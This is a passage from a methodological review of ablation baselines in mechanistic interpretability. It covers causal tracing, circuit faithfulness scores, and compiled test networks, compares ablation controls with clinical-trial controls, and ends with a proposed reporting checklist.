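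Wang and colleagues found that this head helps with the task. On ordinary prompts, it is active at the second mention of the repeated name and signals the repetition by attending to the first. Zhang and Nanda found that noise largely removed this attention pattern, probably because a first-layer head receives the noisy vectors directly. The "harmful" label is therefore most likely an artefact of the noise.

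Noise also disturbed the name mover heads in later layers. On ordinary prompts, these heads put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but after noise the heads put 26% on the correct name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. This recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half of it after noise, so the noise had damaged more than the signal from those heads.

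A similar problem appeared on a task in which GPT-2 small has to predict a year later than the one in the prompt. Swapping the year in the prompt identified several attention heads that earlier studies had also found, while adding noise gave scattered results that mostly didn't match those studies.

### Optimal ablation on the same task

Li and Janson repeated causal tracing on GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's token vectors with a fitted constant. For each component, they chose the constant that maximized the network's recovery when they restored that component. They fitted the constants on 60% of the prompts and measured the effects on the other 40%.

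On the test prompts, the average probability of the right answer was 30.6% normally, 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant. Noise probably did less damage because it left some information about the subject in place.

The two methods also gave different pictures of the attention layers at the last token of the prompt. These are the shares of the lost probability that came back when Li and Janson restored five neighbouring layers:

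| Attention layers restored | Noise | Optimal constant |
|---|---|---|
| Best window | 20.2% | 42.6% |
| Average for windows centred on layers 15–23 | 7.0% | 1.7% |

The best window had about 25 times the average effect of the middle windows with the constant, compared with about three times with noise. Li and Janson could even detect the effects of single layers. Attention layers 30, 32 and 34 each restored more than 8% on their own.

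Replacing the noise with fitted constants made the localisation sharper, whereas replacing it with real subjects, as Zhang and Nanda did, had made it weaker. The results don't contradict each other because they concern different components. The fitted constants support Meng and colleagues' finding that attention matters at the end of the prompt, but they don't settle the dispute about the middle MLP blocks. The constants also make each effect a best case, but this applies to every layer, so it can't easily explain the contrast between layers.

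### Editing as a check on localisation

Meng and colleagues also argued for their hypothesis using ROME, a method they developed that changes the weights of one MLP block so that the network gives a new answer, such as placing the Space Needle in Paris. Averaged over many facts, the edits generalised best when they targeted the subject's last token and the middle layers. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation because it matched the causal tracing results.

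In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. They reasoned that if tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. But the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

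ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points.

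The link between tracing and editing was strongest when the goal was to make the network give the right answer despite a noisy subject, because both then used the same corrupted input. Even then, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variation in editing success, and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than following the tracing results. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they located facts by setting values to zero, so noise isn't the whole reason for the mismatch.

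Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing tests where information about a fact is present during a normal run, while editing tests where a change in the weights can best override it. Layers add to the residual stream one after another, so an edit in one layer may override information from several others. A successful edit in the middle layers is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored there. But the lack of correlation doesn't refute causal tracing, and Hase and colleagues still think it gives useful information about where MLP blocks represent facts.

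The original claim was too strong. The evidence still supports a role for MLP blocks at the subject's last token and for later attention layers that bring information to the end of the prompt. It gives much weaker support for the claim that recall is sharply concentrated in the middle MLP blocks, because that peak depended heavily on the noise and on restoring several blocks at once.

### The indirect object circuit's 87%

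Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit kept 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. They described the circuit in terms of particular connections and token positions but tested it by mean-ablating whole heads. A head in the circuit kept its normal output only at its assigned positions. They computed each average from about seven altered sentences per template.

Miller and colleagues tested the same circuit with other procedures:

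| Change to the test | Effect on faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resampled values instead of means | Lower, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads |
| Ablate heads or connections outside the circuit at every position, but leave those inside it intact everywhere | Lower |
| Average over more reference sentences | Higher |
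| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Ablating a head changes its input to every later component, while ablating a connection changes the input to only one. The version with connections and specified positions is closest to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described, and its median score was well over 100%. Such a score doesn't show that the circuit describes the network any better than a score of 87% would, because something the test removed, or the values that replaced it, must have affected the result.

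Resampling and the choice of reference set probably affected the scores for the same reason. A resampled value is equivalent to an average over one input, and averages over fewer inputs tend to change a head's output more, so the scores fell. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* also found lower faithfulness under resampling than under mean ablation.

The order of averaging changes how much each prompt counts. Suppose the full network has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2 ÷ 2.25, or 89%. Calculating each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Both calculations are correct, but the second gives much more weight to prompts on which the full network only slightly prefers one name over the other.

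The baseline can also change how the circuit compares with others. Li and Janson searched for circuits that outperformed the one Wang and colleagues had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a 29% lower loss than the manual one. Under the other baselines, even smaller circuits had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence that misleading replacement values had made the manual circuit look worse than it was. But optimal ablation's fitted constants can also make up for missing parts of a circuit, which would narrow the gap between a good circuit and a mediocre one.

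### Differences between prompts

An average close to 100% can hide large errors on individual prompts. Miller and colleagues found that faithfulness could vary by as much as 50 percentage points across the middle half of the prompts, and a few outliers scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Such outliers can occur when the full network's logit difference is close to zero. If it is 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. The wide spread among ordinary prompts is more worrying because it suggests that errors in opposite directions partly cancel in the average. Scores were also consistently higher for one order of the names than for the other.

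They found similar problems with two other published circuits. One completes descriptions of Python functions in a four-layer model. When they ablated connections, this circuit did much better with means than with resampled values. The other circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Its accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced means with values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport. Mean-ablating the whole model gave roughly the 33% accuracy expected from guessing, but using values from the other athlete's prompt gave 0%, because they always supplied evidence for a wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these values. This doesn't refute the original study, which was designed to locate where recall happens rather than to find every component the task needs.

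Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether one circuit can describe the whole indirect object task. They wrote seven variants of the task, with changes such as three people instead of two, passive sentences, or letters instead of names. They searched for a separate circuit on each variant, keeping the top 5% of connections, and tested it on related variants. They counted a failure only when a circuit did worse on a related variant than that variant's own circuit, by more than sampling noise could explain.

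| Pairs of variants | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object task, GPT-2 small | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Indirect object task, three models | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Four tasks, three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

These circuits are newly discovered, so the results don't directly test the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found. A one-way failure is also compatible with a shared mechanism, since one variant may require everything the other does plus something extra. But the failures can be large. On a task about which object is in which box, a circuit for questions about the first object in the list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

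When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions. This fits the finding by Bayat Makou and colleagues that different circuits for copying generally implement the same mechanism, so the problem may depend on the task.

Rai and colleagues also showed that high faithfulness doesn't imply a single mechanism. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. Searching on an equal mixture of the two tasks gave one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. Nearly all its connections were in at least one of the separate circuits. A circuit for the indirect object task could also combine several mechanisms and still have a good average score.

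The 87% figure is accurate for the procedure that produced it, but as a general measure it overstates how completely the circuit explains the task. The evidence that the circuit's heads take part in the task is stronger. When Zhang and Nanda restored heads one at a time, every head they detected was already in the circuit, whether they had corrupted the input with noise or a swapped name. Which of the circuit's heads they detected depended on which names they corrupted. They missed most of the name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, but found all three with nearly every combination of method and metric when they changed the first two names instead.

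### A compiled network with two correct circuits

Nobody knows the complete mechanism in GPT-2, so it can be hard to tell whether a test is wrong or a circuit is incomplete. Researchers can avoid this problem with Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. They know exactly what the network computes because they wrote the program.

One such network calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", it outputs 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. Its second-layer attention head has a direct connection from the input, and the network uses only the position of each character from this connection. The head presumably needs the positions to tell earlier characters from later ones.

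Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on the baseline:

- Under zero ablation, the position information disappears and the network fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit.
- Under resample ablation, the replacement comes from another input at the same position. The third character is in third place in every input, so the output doesn't change and the connection can be left out.

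Mean ablation can give either answer, depending on how the average is taken. Averaging separately at each position preserves the information, but taking a single average over all positions destroys it, because every character then gets the same value.

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, used this network and another compiled one to test three methods of finding circuits automatically. One was their own, ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes each connection whose ablation does little harm. They defined the correct circuit as the one the network needs under zero ablation, but in the main comparison all three methods used resample ablation or an approximation to it. The scoring therefore penalized a method for leaving out the positional connection, even though the network doesn't need that connection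 under resample ablation.

Miller and colleagues redefined the correct answer as the circuit needed under resample ablation, and all three methods then recovered it perfectly. For two of the methods, they had also switched from ablating whole components to ablating connections, which may have contributed to the improvement. ACDC already ablated connections, so the switch can't explain its perfect score. Conmy and colleagues had found that ACDC also fully recovered the original circuits when it ablated with zeros, so it succeeded whenever the search and the correct answer used the same baseline.

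In this case, changing the baseline changed the question. Zero ablation gives a circuit that includes working out a character's position, and resampling gives a smaller circuit without that step. Both circuits are correct for the same program, so knowing the program isn't enough to decide whether the step is part of the task.

The same mismatch can affect tests on ordinary language models, where researchers often score a search method by how closely its results match a circuit found by hand. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC tends to miss the heads that work against the right answer in the indirect object task. Wang and colleagues tested their hand-found circuit for this task with mean ablation, while ACDC used values from altered prompts, so ACDC may have missed a head because its search was poor or because its baseline was different. Miller and colleagues therefore warn against treating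 overlap with a hand-found circuit as a measure of quality unless both used the same ablation method.

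## How far the clinical comparison carries over

Comparing a new circuit's score with that of a circuit another team tested under a different baseline is much like comparing new patients with past patients. In both cases, something other than the thing under study has changed. Other parts of the analogy between ablation and clinical trials are weaker, and some fail.

### Earlier comparisons with neuroscience and medicine

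Researchers have more often compared ablation with brain lesions than with clinical trials. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) took the method from neuroscience, where researchers damage or silence part of a brain and see what the animal can no longer do. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats ablation as the same kind of experiment, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair, also notes the parallel. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) warns that networks often spread one feature over many neurons, which limits what ablating a few of them can reveal.

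Other researchers have borrowed ideas from medicine. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares interpretability claims without a measure of uncertainty to clinical trials reported without confidence intervals. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues cite GRADE, a system for rating the quality of medical evidence, as a precedent for the shared standards they want in interpretability.

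In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) used a placebo control for training rather than ablation. They trained a small language model on harmful medical advice and tested it on 93 prompts describing emergencies. The original model recommended urgent care in 29% of cases, and the harmful training lowered this by 9 to 29 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The placebo model was trained the same way except with correct advice, and its rate did not change significantly. But its interval ran from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 18, so the experiment can't show that training on correct advice has no effect.

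The pairings below go further than these works do. They are reasoning by analogy, not experimental findings.

| Clinical design | Closest counterpart in ablation | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| The same patient with and without treatment at the same moment (impossible) | Ablated and unablated runs on the same input | Only networks allow it |
| Results from past patients | A score or threshold from an earlier paper | Researchers can usually repeat the old test |
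| A pooled group of outside patients | Mean ablation | It averages internal values, not outcomes |
| An unmatched outside patient | Resample ablation | A poor match causes harm as well as noise |
| A matched patient | Counterfactual ablation | The partner differs on purpose in the detail under study |
| Controls chosen by their outcomes | Optimal ablation | The direction of the bias is known |
| A sham operation | Size-matched null | A network has no expectations to match |

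Zero ablation has no good counterpart among control groups. It is more like removing an organ and putting nothing in its place.

### A closer control than any trial has

A doctor can see how a patient does with a treatment or without it, but never both at once. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and it is why trials compare groups. An ablation experiment doesn't have this problem, because researchers can run the same network on the same input with and without the ablation.

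Using the same prompts with and without the ablation makes small effects much easier to detect. Suppose three prompts have logit differences of 5, 3 and 1 without the ablation and 4, 2 and 0 with it. The ablation lowered each by 1. If the researcher had used different prompts for the two conditions, the variation between prompts could easily have hidden the drop.

Kousar and Zia checked that nothing else differed between their two conditions by running all their ablation code without changing any values. The predictions were identical to those of the normal network.

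Some animal experiments come close to this design. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes experiments in which researchers alternate normal sessions with sessions in which they temporarily silence part of a monkey's brain. This controls for differences between animals and for gradual changes within one animal. But the sessions happen at different times, and the animal remembers the earlier ones.

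The closest clinical design is probably the n-of-1 trial, in which one patient alternates between treatments. Such a trial can give good evidence about that patient but very little about anyone else. Similarly, the 50,000 images in Kousar and Zia's experiment provide repeated measurements of one network. The confidence intervals cover variation between images, but Kousar and Zia couldn't estimate variation between training runs because only one trained copy of each model size is public. Another copy with the same design might rely on different blocks.

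### Where historical controls come back in

A network with fixed weights doesn't change over time as medical care does. When Kousar and Zia repeated an earlier set of null ablations, they got the same result on every image. But the problem of historical controls does arise when researchers compare new results with published ones.

Miller and colleagues listed the methods of seven earlier circuit studies, and no two were the same. They differed in what the researchers ablated, which values they inserted, at which token positions, and whether they were trying to break the behaviour or restore it. If a new circuit scores 92% and an old one scored 87%, the new circuit may be better, or the researchers testing it may have averaged over more reference sentences.

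A threshold chosen for one network can also be unsuitable for another. Kousar and Zia's margin for a negligible content effect is 0.10 percentage points, which is about 30% of the average damage from ablating one block in the smallest MambaVision but about 90% in the largest. In a still more robust network, every possible result could count as negligible under the same threshold.

Some AI evaluations literally use historical controls. *Harness Self-Evolution for Long-Horizon Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revises the software around an AI agent and keeps a revision if the agent then passes more tests. By default, the system compares the new pass rate with stored results, but it can use a fresh run of the current version instead. The paper warns that even if the source of the stored results is known, the service or environment may have changed since they were recorded.

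### Replacement values as comparison patients

Mean ablation resembles a pooled control group because both depend on which inputs or patients are pooled. Selective choice can also skew both. A researcher who tries several reference sets and reports only the most favourable has the same problem as a trial planner who picks past trials by their results.

But a trial averages outcomes, such as the share of patients who recovered, while mean ablation averages a component's outputs before the rest of the network processes them. This is like predicting the outcome for one imaginary patient who has the group's average age, weight and blood pressure. It is why mean ablation was misleading in the earlier example, where the output was the distance from 3. Both real values gave the same output, but their average gave a different one.

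Resample ablation is closer to a pooled control group in this respect, because researchers run the network with each borrowed value, which is like an unmatched patient, and then average the results.

In a trial, comparing each treated patient with a randomly chosen control adds noise, but the noise averages out over enough patients. In ablation, random values also tend to disturb the network more than the mean does. More draws would give a more precise estimate of this extra damage but wouldn't remove it. In the smallest MambaVision, resample ablation lowered accuracy by an average of 0.18 points more than mean ablation. The two methods still ranked the blocks in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.96.

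Counterfactual ablation resembles matching, and it can fail through what epidemiologists call overmatching. Suppose researchers want to know whether factory dust causes lung disease, and compare each sick worker with a healthy one from the same workshop. They may find no link because both workers in each pair breathed the same dust. Similarly, comparing a pair of prompts can't reveal a component that responds only to what the prompts share.

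Matching can still add useful information. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) studied prompts in which a word's usual meaning conflicts with another meaning. The researchers copied internal values from a neutral version of the same item into the run with the conflict, and measured how far the model's behaviour recovered. They then repeated this 50 times per model with values from a different item. In all five models, the matched values restored more of the behaviour than any of the 50 unmatched repeats, so the recovery depended on information specific to the item.

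A good clinical match is as similar as possible to the treated patient, whereas a counterfactual input often has the opposite answer. Replacing a component's value with its value on the counterfactual input can therefore reverse the component's signal instead of only removing it, which can make the measured effect larger. Similarly, a trial that compared a drug for raising blood pressure with one for lowering it would find a larger difference than a trial against a placebo.

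### The replacement value is part of the intervention

The most important difference is where the borrowed information enters the calculation:

- Clinical trial: effect = outcome of treated patients − outcome of controls
- Ablation: gap = performance with the replacement value − performance of the unablated run

Historical controls affect only the comparison outcome in a trial. A poorly chosen group makes the comparison misleading, but it doesn't change how the treated patients fare. In an ablation, the replacement value changes what the network does, so it affects the ablated network's result, which corresponds to the treated patients' outcome.

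The replacement value in an ablation is more like a replacement heart valve than a control group. The patient's condition after surgery depends on both the loss of the old valve and how well the new one works. If the new valve leaks, the patient's symptoms are poor evidence of what the old valve did. Similarly, an ablation gap can include harm from the replacement value misleading the rest of the network (spoofing) as well as harm from losing the original component's information (deletion).

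The choice of replacement value sometimes makes little difference. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) zeroed some of a language model's weights to imitate brain damage, then repeated the test with those weights set to the average of their weight matrix. The averages were about 0.2% as large as the removed weights, and the model's predictions changed by nearly the same amount as with zeros. Comparing zeroing to a lesion is reasonable in that case, but it would be misleading for massive activations, whose averages are very large.

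### What lesion studies add

Neuroscientists distinguish two ways a brain area can be necessary for a task. An "instructive" area supplies information the task needs, while a "permissive" area supplies only the background activity that keeps another area working. Comparing zero and mean ablation helps researchers draw a similar distinction between the varying and constant parts of a component's output.

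Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, had to work much harder to separate the two roles. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and used light to silence the primary visual cortex. Silencing it on some trials severely impaired detection. When they silenced it throughout every session, the mice largely recovered by the first full day. The recovery could mean that the area had been only permissive and the rest of the brain had adjusted, or that the mice had switched to another source of information.

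The researchers then returned to silencing the area on only some trials, and the impairment came back. They concluded that the area is normally instructive but that other areas can take over. If the brain had simply adjusted to the missing background activity, the mice should have coped with occasional silencing too.

An interpretability researcher can get comparable evidence from two runs, ablating with zeros in one and with the mean in the other. But the parallel doesn't extend to recovery, because mice can learn between trials and a network with fixed weights can't. The network's self-repair happens in the same run as the ablation, so there is no later recovery to study.

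Quintana and colleagues also damaged a brain area for touch in other mice, to check whether surgery alone would impair vision. This damage had a much smaller effect. Ablating random components in the same layers is a similar control, because it also tests whether damage elsewhere would do the same harm.

### Shams and scrambled disturbances

The machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that an adequate placebo may not exist for treatments such as surgery. A size-matched null for an ablation is much easier to make. The researcher keeps the block's output and adds a scrambled disturbance to it, much as a surgeon might make the incision without operating on the joint.

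The comparison with sham surgery holds only in part. A sham operation is partly meant to give both groups of patients the same expectations, and a network has no expectations about its treatment. A sham should also do no more harm than the parts of the operation it copies. Scrambling failed this requirement in the first layer of DeiT-Small, where it did far more damage than the real ablation, which is a reason to doubt it as a control there.

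### Selection instead of randomisation

Researchers choose which components to ablate, usually because of a hypothesis or an earlier measurement, rather than assigning them at random. Random assignment matters less here than in medicine, where it makes the treated and control groups similar. The ablated and unablated runs of a network already differ only in the ablation.

Selection matters when researchers claim that some components have larger effects than others. Peto and colleagues warned that the first published studies of a new treatment almost always exaggerate its benefit, because trials with large differences attract the most attention. Picking the attention heads with the largest measured effects creates the same bias, so Huang measured the chosen heads again on new prompts.

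Comparing the chosen components with random ones helps to show that the chosen ones have an unusually large effect, but it can't show that the researcher's explanation of the effect is correct. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* describes an experiment in which researchers had complete access to a simulated chip that ran three video games, and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations such as addition and are not specific to any game, so it would be a mistake to conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor".

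### Rarity, ethics and expense

Medicine's main reasons for using historical controls mostly don't apply to networks. Researchers can generate thousands of prompts for many tasks, so small samples are less of a problem. No patient has to go without a treatment. Repeating a test is often quick. Kousar and Zia could run the smallest MambaVision on all 50,000 images in about two minutes, and testing one block with the real ablation and six nulls took 14 minutes.

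*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* similarly argues that researchers have full access to a network, can change any part of it and can construct their own null comparisons. With 20 random nulls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, which is already below 0.05, and more draws allow finer p-values.

An old result may sometimes be the only comparison available. A behaviour may occur on only a few inputs, fitting optimal constants can be slow on large models, and comparing several training runs means paying for each one. Outside researchers may also lack access to a company's weights. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that a placebo model requires an additional trained version, which outsiders may be able to get only from the model's developer. For most small public models, other comparisons are available.

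### Which way the bias runs

A harsh baseline, meaning one that does a lot of damage beyond removing information, has opposite effects in the two main tests. Suppose the full network's logit difference is 4:

| Test | Mild baseline | Harsh baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout: logit difference that remains | 3 | 1 |
| Apparent importance of the component | 1 | 3 |
| Keep-only: logit difference of the circuit | 3.6 | 2.4 |
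| Faithfulness | 90% | 60% |

In the knockout test, the extra damage from a harsh baseline makes the component look more important. In the keep-only test, the extra damage comes from ablating the components outside the circuit, but it makes the circuit itself look worse. A harsh baseline therefore makes it easier to show that a component matters and harder to show that a circuit is complete.

Historical controls mostly favoured the new therapy, because past patients tended to do worse than current patients would have done without it. Only the knockout test is similarly biased towards the claim researchers usually want to make. A researcher who applied the clinical lesson directly might distrust a low faithfulness score for the wrong reason, expecting the true score to be even lower.

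The closest match to the clinical bias is in the "loss recovered" score for sparse autoencoders, which compares the autoencoder with zero ablation. The damage from zero ablation makes the autoencoder look better, just as poor care in the control group makes a new drug look better.

Faithfulness scores that subtract the fully ablated network's result can behave the same way. Suppose the full network has a logit difference of 4. With a mild baseline, the circuit has a logit difference of 2 and the fully ablated network has 0, so the score is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. If a harsher baseline lowers the circuit to 1 and the fully ablated network to −4, the score rises to 5 ÷ 8, or 63%, even though the circuit's logit difference fell.

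The direction of error can be easier to predict in ablation than in trials with historical controls, where individual comparisons can err either way. Li and Janson's proof implies that spoofing can only raise the gap under a total ablation, but it covers only the loss used to choose the optimal constant. On another metric, a replacement value can favour the right answer by accident and make a component look unimportant or a circuit look better than it is.

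A harsh replacement value can exaggerate a component's importance, while self-repair can make an important component look minor under any baseline. Lesion researchers face a similar pair of errors. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, silencing tissue beyond the target area can exaggerate the area's importance, while sparing part of the area can understate it. A single knockout of a model component may involve both a harsh replacement value and self-repair. Their effects won't generally cancel, and the size of the performance gap alone isn't enough to tell which is larger.

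## A default for choosing and reporting a baseline

An ablation gap can be too large or too small for reasons unrelated to the component, so several research groups have published advice on running and reporting ablations. The earlier advice is mostly about the replacement value, while the two 2026 checklists focus on checks and comparisons.

| Source | Replacement value | Other main advice |
|---|---|---|
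| Zhang and Nanda | Values from a prompt with similar key words swapped in | Use logit difference and avoid probability |
| Heimersheim and Nanda | Values from several altered prompts | Compute several metrics and trust logit difference most |
| Li and Janson | The constant that harms performance least | Compare with the unablated network's predictions |
| Miller and colleagues | Whatever fits the task the circuit should perform | Describe the exact procedure |
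| Huang | Zero | Test the code, use a continuous metric and run matched controls on new prompts |
| Kousar and Zia | The mean | Run size-matched nulls and ablate groups as well as single blocks |

### Where the advice conflicts

Researchers disagree mainly over whether to use altered prompts or fitted constants. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer altered prompts to zero or mean ablation "in most situations", because the researcher can choose which detail to change. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", for example, an Italian version tests where the model represents the language, while "The Louvre is in" tests how it recalls a landmark's location. Li and Janson, whose fitted constant doesn't need prompt pairs, object that someone has to invent suitable pairs for every new task and that the choice is subjective.

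Much of this disagreement comes from asking different questions. Altered prompts are good for finding components that respond to a known difference, whereas Li and Janson want to know how well the network could perform without a given component. A researcher could reasonably ask both questions.

Researchers also disagree, less obviously, about what makes a good pair. Zhang and Nanda swap "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum", which gives an ordinary prompt with a different answer. Li and Janson use a task where GPT-2 has to name a year later than the one in the prompt. Following earlier work, they change the prompt's year to end in "01", so that no later year is a better answer than another. The first kind of replacement will usually do more damage because it favours a wrong answer, while the second favours none. If researchers report only "counterfactual ablation", readers can't tell which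 kind they used.

The evidence for all this advice is fairly narrow. Zhang and Nanda tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, and only by restoring original values in a corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda are summarising their own experience. Huang used only zero ablation and names mean and resample ablation as natural checks that remain to be done. Miller and colleagues argue that there is often no clearly correct method. A default should therefore be a rule for matching the baseline to the claim, along with checks that apply to any baseline:

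1. Write down the claim.
2. Choose the baseline that matches it.
3. Add optimal ablation as a lower bound.
4. Run matched control ablations under the same baseline.
5. Repeat the ablation on an unrelated task.
6. Measure the effects on data that played no part in choosing the components.
7. Fix all these choices before the main run.
8. Report every baseline tried.

Each step has support from published work, but the procedure as a whole is a proposal that still needs testing.

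### Stating the claim

In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that interpretability researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. They examined ten papers, including those by Wang and colleagues and by Conmy and colleagues. Six discussed some assumptions, but none had a section setting them out. The sample was small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common the omission is. A check of 30 papers also found no such section, but this is weak evidence because the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue.

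They ask authors to do five things:

- Say whether the claim is causal.
- Name the method that supports it.
- Number the assumptions it depends on.
- Test each core assumption, or say what finding would count against it.
- Explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed.

For the indirect object circuit, the assumptions would include that no other route through the network does the task and that ablation doesn't activate a dormant route. The backup name movers are a known exception to the second assumption.

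Huang gives a useful scale for wording claims. From weakest to strongest, the levels are correlation, decodability (researchers can read the information from the component), an effect of intervening, a task-specific contribution, and a mechanistic role. Ablation with matched controls can support the claim that a head "affects" copying. Saying it "specialises in" copying requires at least a second task, and saying it "finds the earlier occurrence of the word" requires a test of what the head computes, such as causal scrubbing. Huang places the five copying heads in GPT-2 small at the third level, because the evidence that they were specific to copying weakened in a larger run.

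### Matching the baseline to the claim

| Claim | Main baseline |
|---|---|
| The network needs this component to be present at all | Zero |
| The component's response to a particular detail affects the answer | Counterfactual, with pairs that differ in that detail |
| The component's variation across the task affects the answer | Mean or resample, over a stated reference set |

Counterfactual ablation is the best starting point when good pairs exist and the researcher has no more specific claim in mind. The values it inserts are realistic, and the pair makes the question explicit. However, one pair design is rarely enough. Zhang and Nanda recommend changing different words in turn.

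If no good pairs are available, the choice is between the mean and resampling. The mean usually disturbs the network less, so it is the better first choice for a knockout test. Resampling is better when the component never outputs its mean value, or when a keep-only test is meant to show that a circuit works whatever ordinary values the other components take.

Kousar and Zia recommend building the reference set from the same kind of input as the test, and recomputing the averages when the input changes. They ran MambaVision-T on 384×384-pixel images instead of 224×224. With averages from the larger images, removing a block's content did 0.23 percentage points more damage than scrambled changes of the same size. With averages from the smaller images, the difference disappeared. The mismatched averages added an irrelevant disturbance to both the real ablation and its control.

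The token position at which researchers measure an effect also matters. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (2026), a paper on ablating sparse autoencoder features, notes that researchers commonly measure each feature at a single position, so a large effect may be due more to that token than to the feature. It recommends that researchers report which positions they measured and how many, and exclude special tokens before averaging.

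It also recommends dividing each effect by the size of the change to the residual stream. The median change was 3.60 for the rarest tenth of features and 14.76 for the most common tenth, so raw effects come from changes of very different sizes. Dividing by size assumes that damage grows roughly in proportion to the change, which may not hold for large changes, so it is safer to report both the raw and the divided effects.

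### Adding a lower bound

If the gap is large even under optimal ablation, a badly chosen constant can't explain the result. But this lower bound doesn't apply to counterfactual ablation.

The search may miss the best constant, so a simple check is to compare the fitted constant with the mean. Since the mean is one of the constants available to the search, the fitted constant should do at least as well on the data used to fit it. If it does worse there, the search has failed, but if it does worse only on new data, it has probably overfitted.

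For a keep-only test, where fitted constants are lenient, researchers should report optimal ablation beside a stricter baseline.

### Controls, a second task and new data

The controls need the same baseline as the main ablation. Zeroing a random head may do far more damage than replacing its output with a value from a paired prompt, so a threshold set using one baseline can't be used to judge an ablation that uses the other.

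*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* expresses the comparison as a single number:

necessity = (accuracy after the control ablation − accuracy after ablating the circuit) ÷ unablated accuracy

If the network scores 80% normally, 70% after a random ablation and 30% after ablating the circuit, the circuit's necessity is (70 − 30) / 80 = 0.5. Researchers can use the same subtraction with a continuous metric, but dividing by the unablated score makes sense only when zero is a meaningful score.

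Kousar and Zia's results for MambaVision-T show why the control matters. Ablating one block lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, more than ablating any other block, but scrambled changes of the same size lowered it by 1.29 points on average. A standard analysis would rank this block as the most important, possibly because it also received the largest disturbance relative to the residual stream.

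The researcher should choose an unrelated task that the network can do, and preferably use several, because a single task may share a step with the main one. The researcher should also repeat the unrelated-task measurements for the control components. Otherwise it is hard to know how large a difference between two tasks is normal.

Researchers need one set of data to choose components and another to measure their effects. Li and Subramani used 1,000 examples per task to find circuits and 200 others to measure accuracy. A researcher who also fits constants should do so without the final test set.

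### Fixing and reporting the choices

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the network, whether to ablate components, connections or whole paths, which values to insert, at which positions, whether to break or restore the behaviour, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Multiplying the options they list gives 384 combinations. Not all of these make sense, but enough do that a researcher could pick one because it gives a favourable result. Choosing past clinical trials by their outcomes carries a similar risk.

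A public plan is the strongest protection, but even a dated file listing the main settings would help. Researchers can still run a pilot, as Kousar and Zia did before setting their margin for a negligible effect. They added a second margin after a reviewer's comments and say readers should treat it as descriptive. This is a good way to handle late changes, since forbidding them would also stop researchers from correcting mistakes.

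A report should include:

- All six of the choices above, and the exact network.
- The source and size of the reference set, the rule for making pairs, or the data and loss used to fit constants.
- The unablated score, and the gap with an interval for every baseline tried.
- The number of controls, how the researcher matched them, and the spread of their effects.
- The variation between prompts, including the worst cases.
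- Any choice made after seeing the results.

When a result depends on fitted parts, such as a trained autoencoder, *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* recommends reporting the range of results across reasonable fitting choices instead of one comparison.

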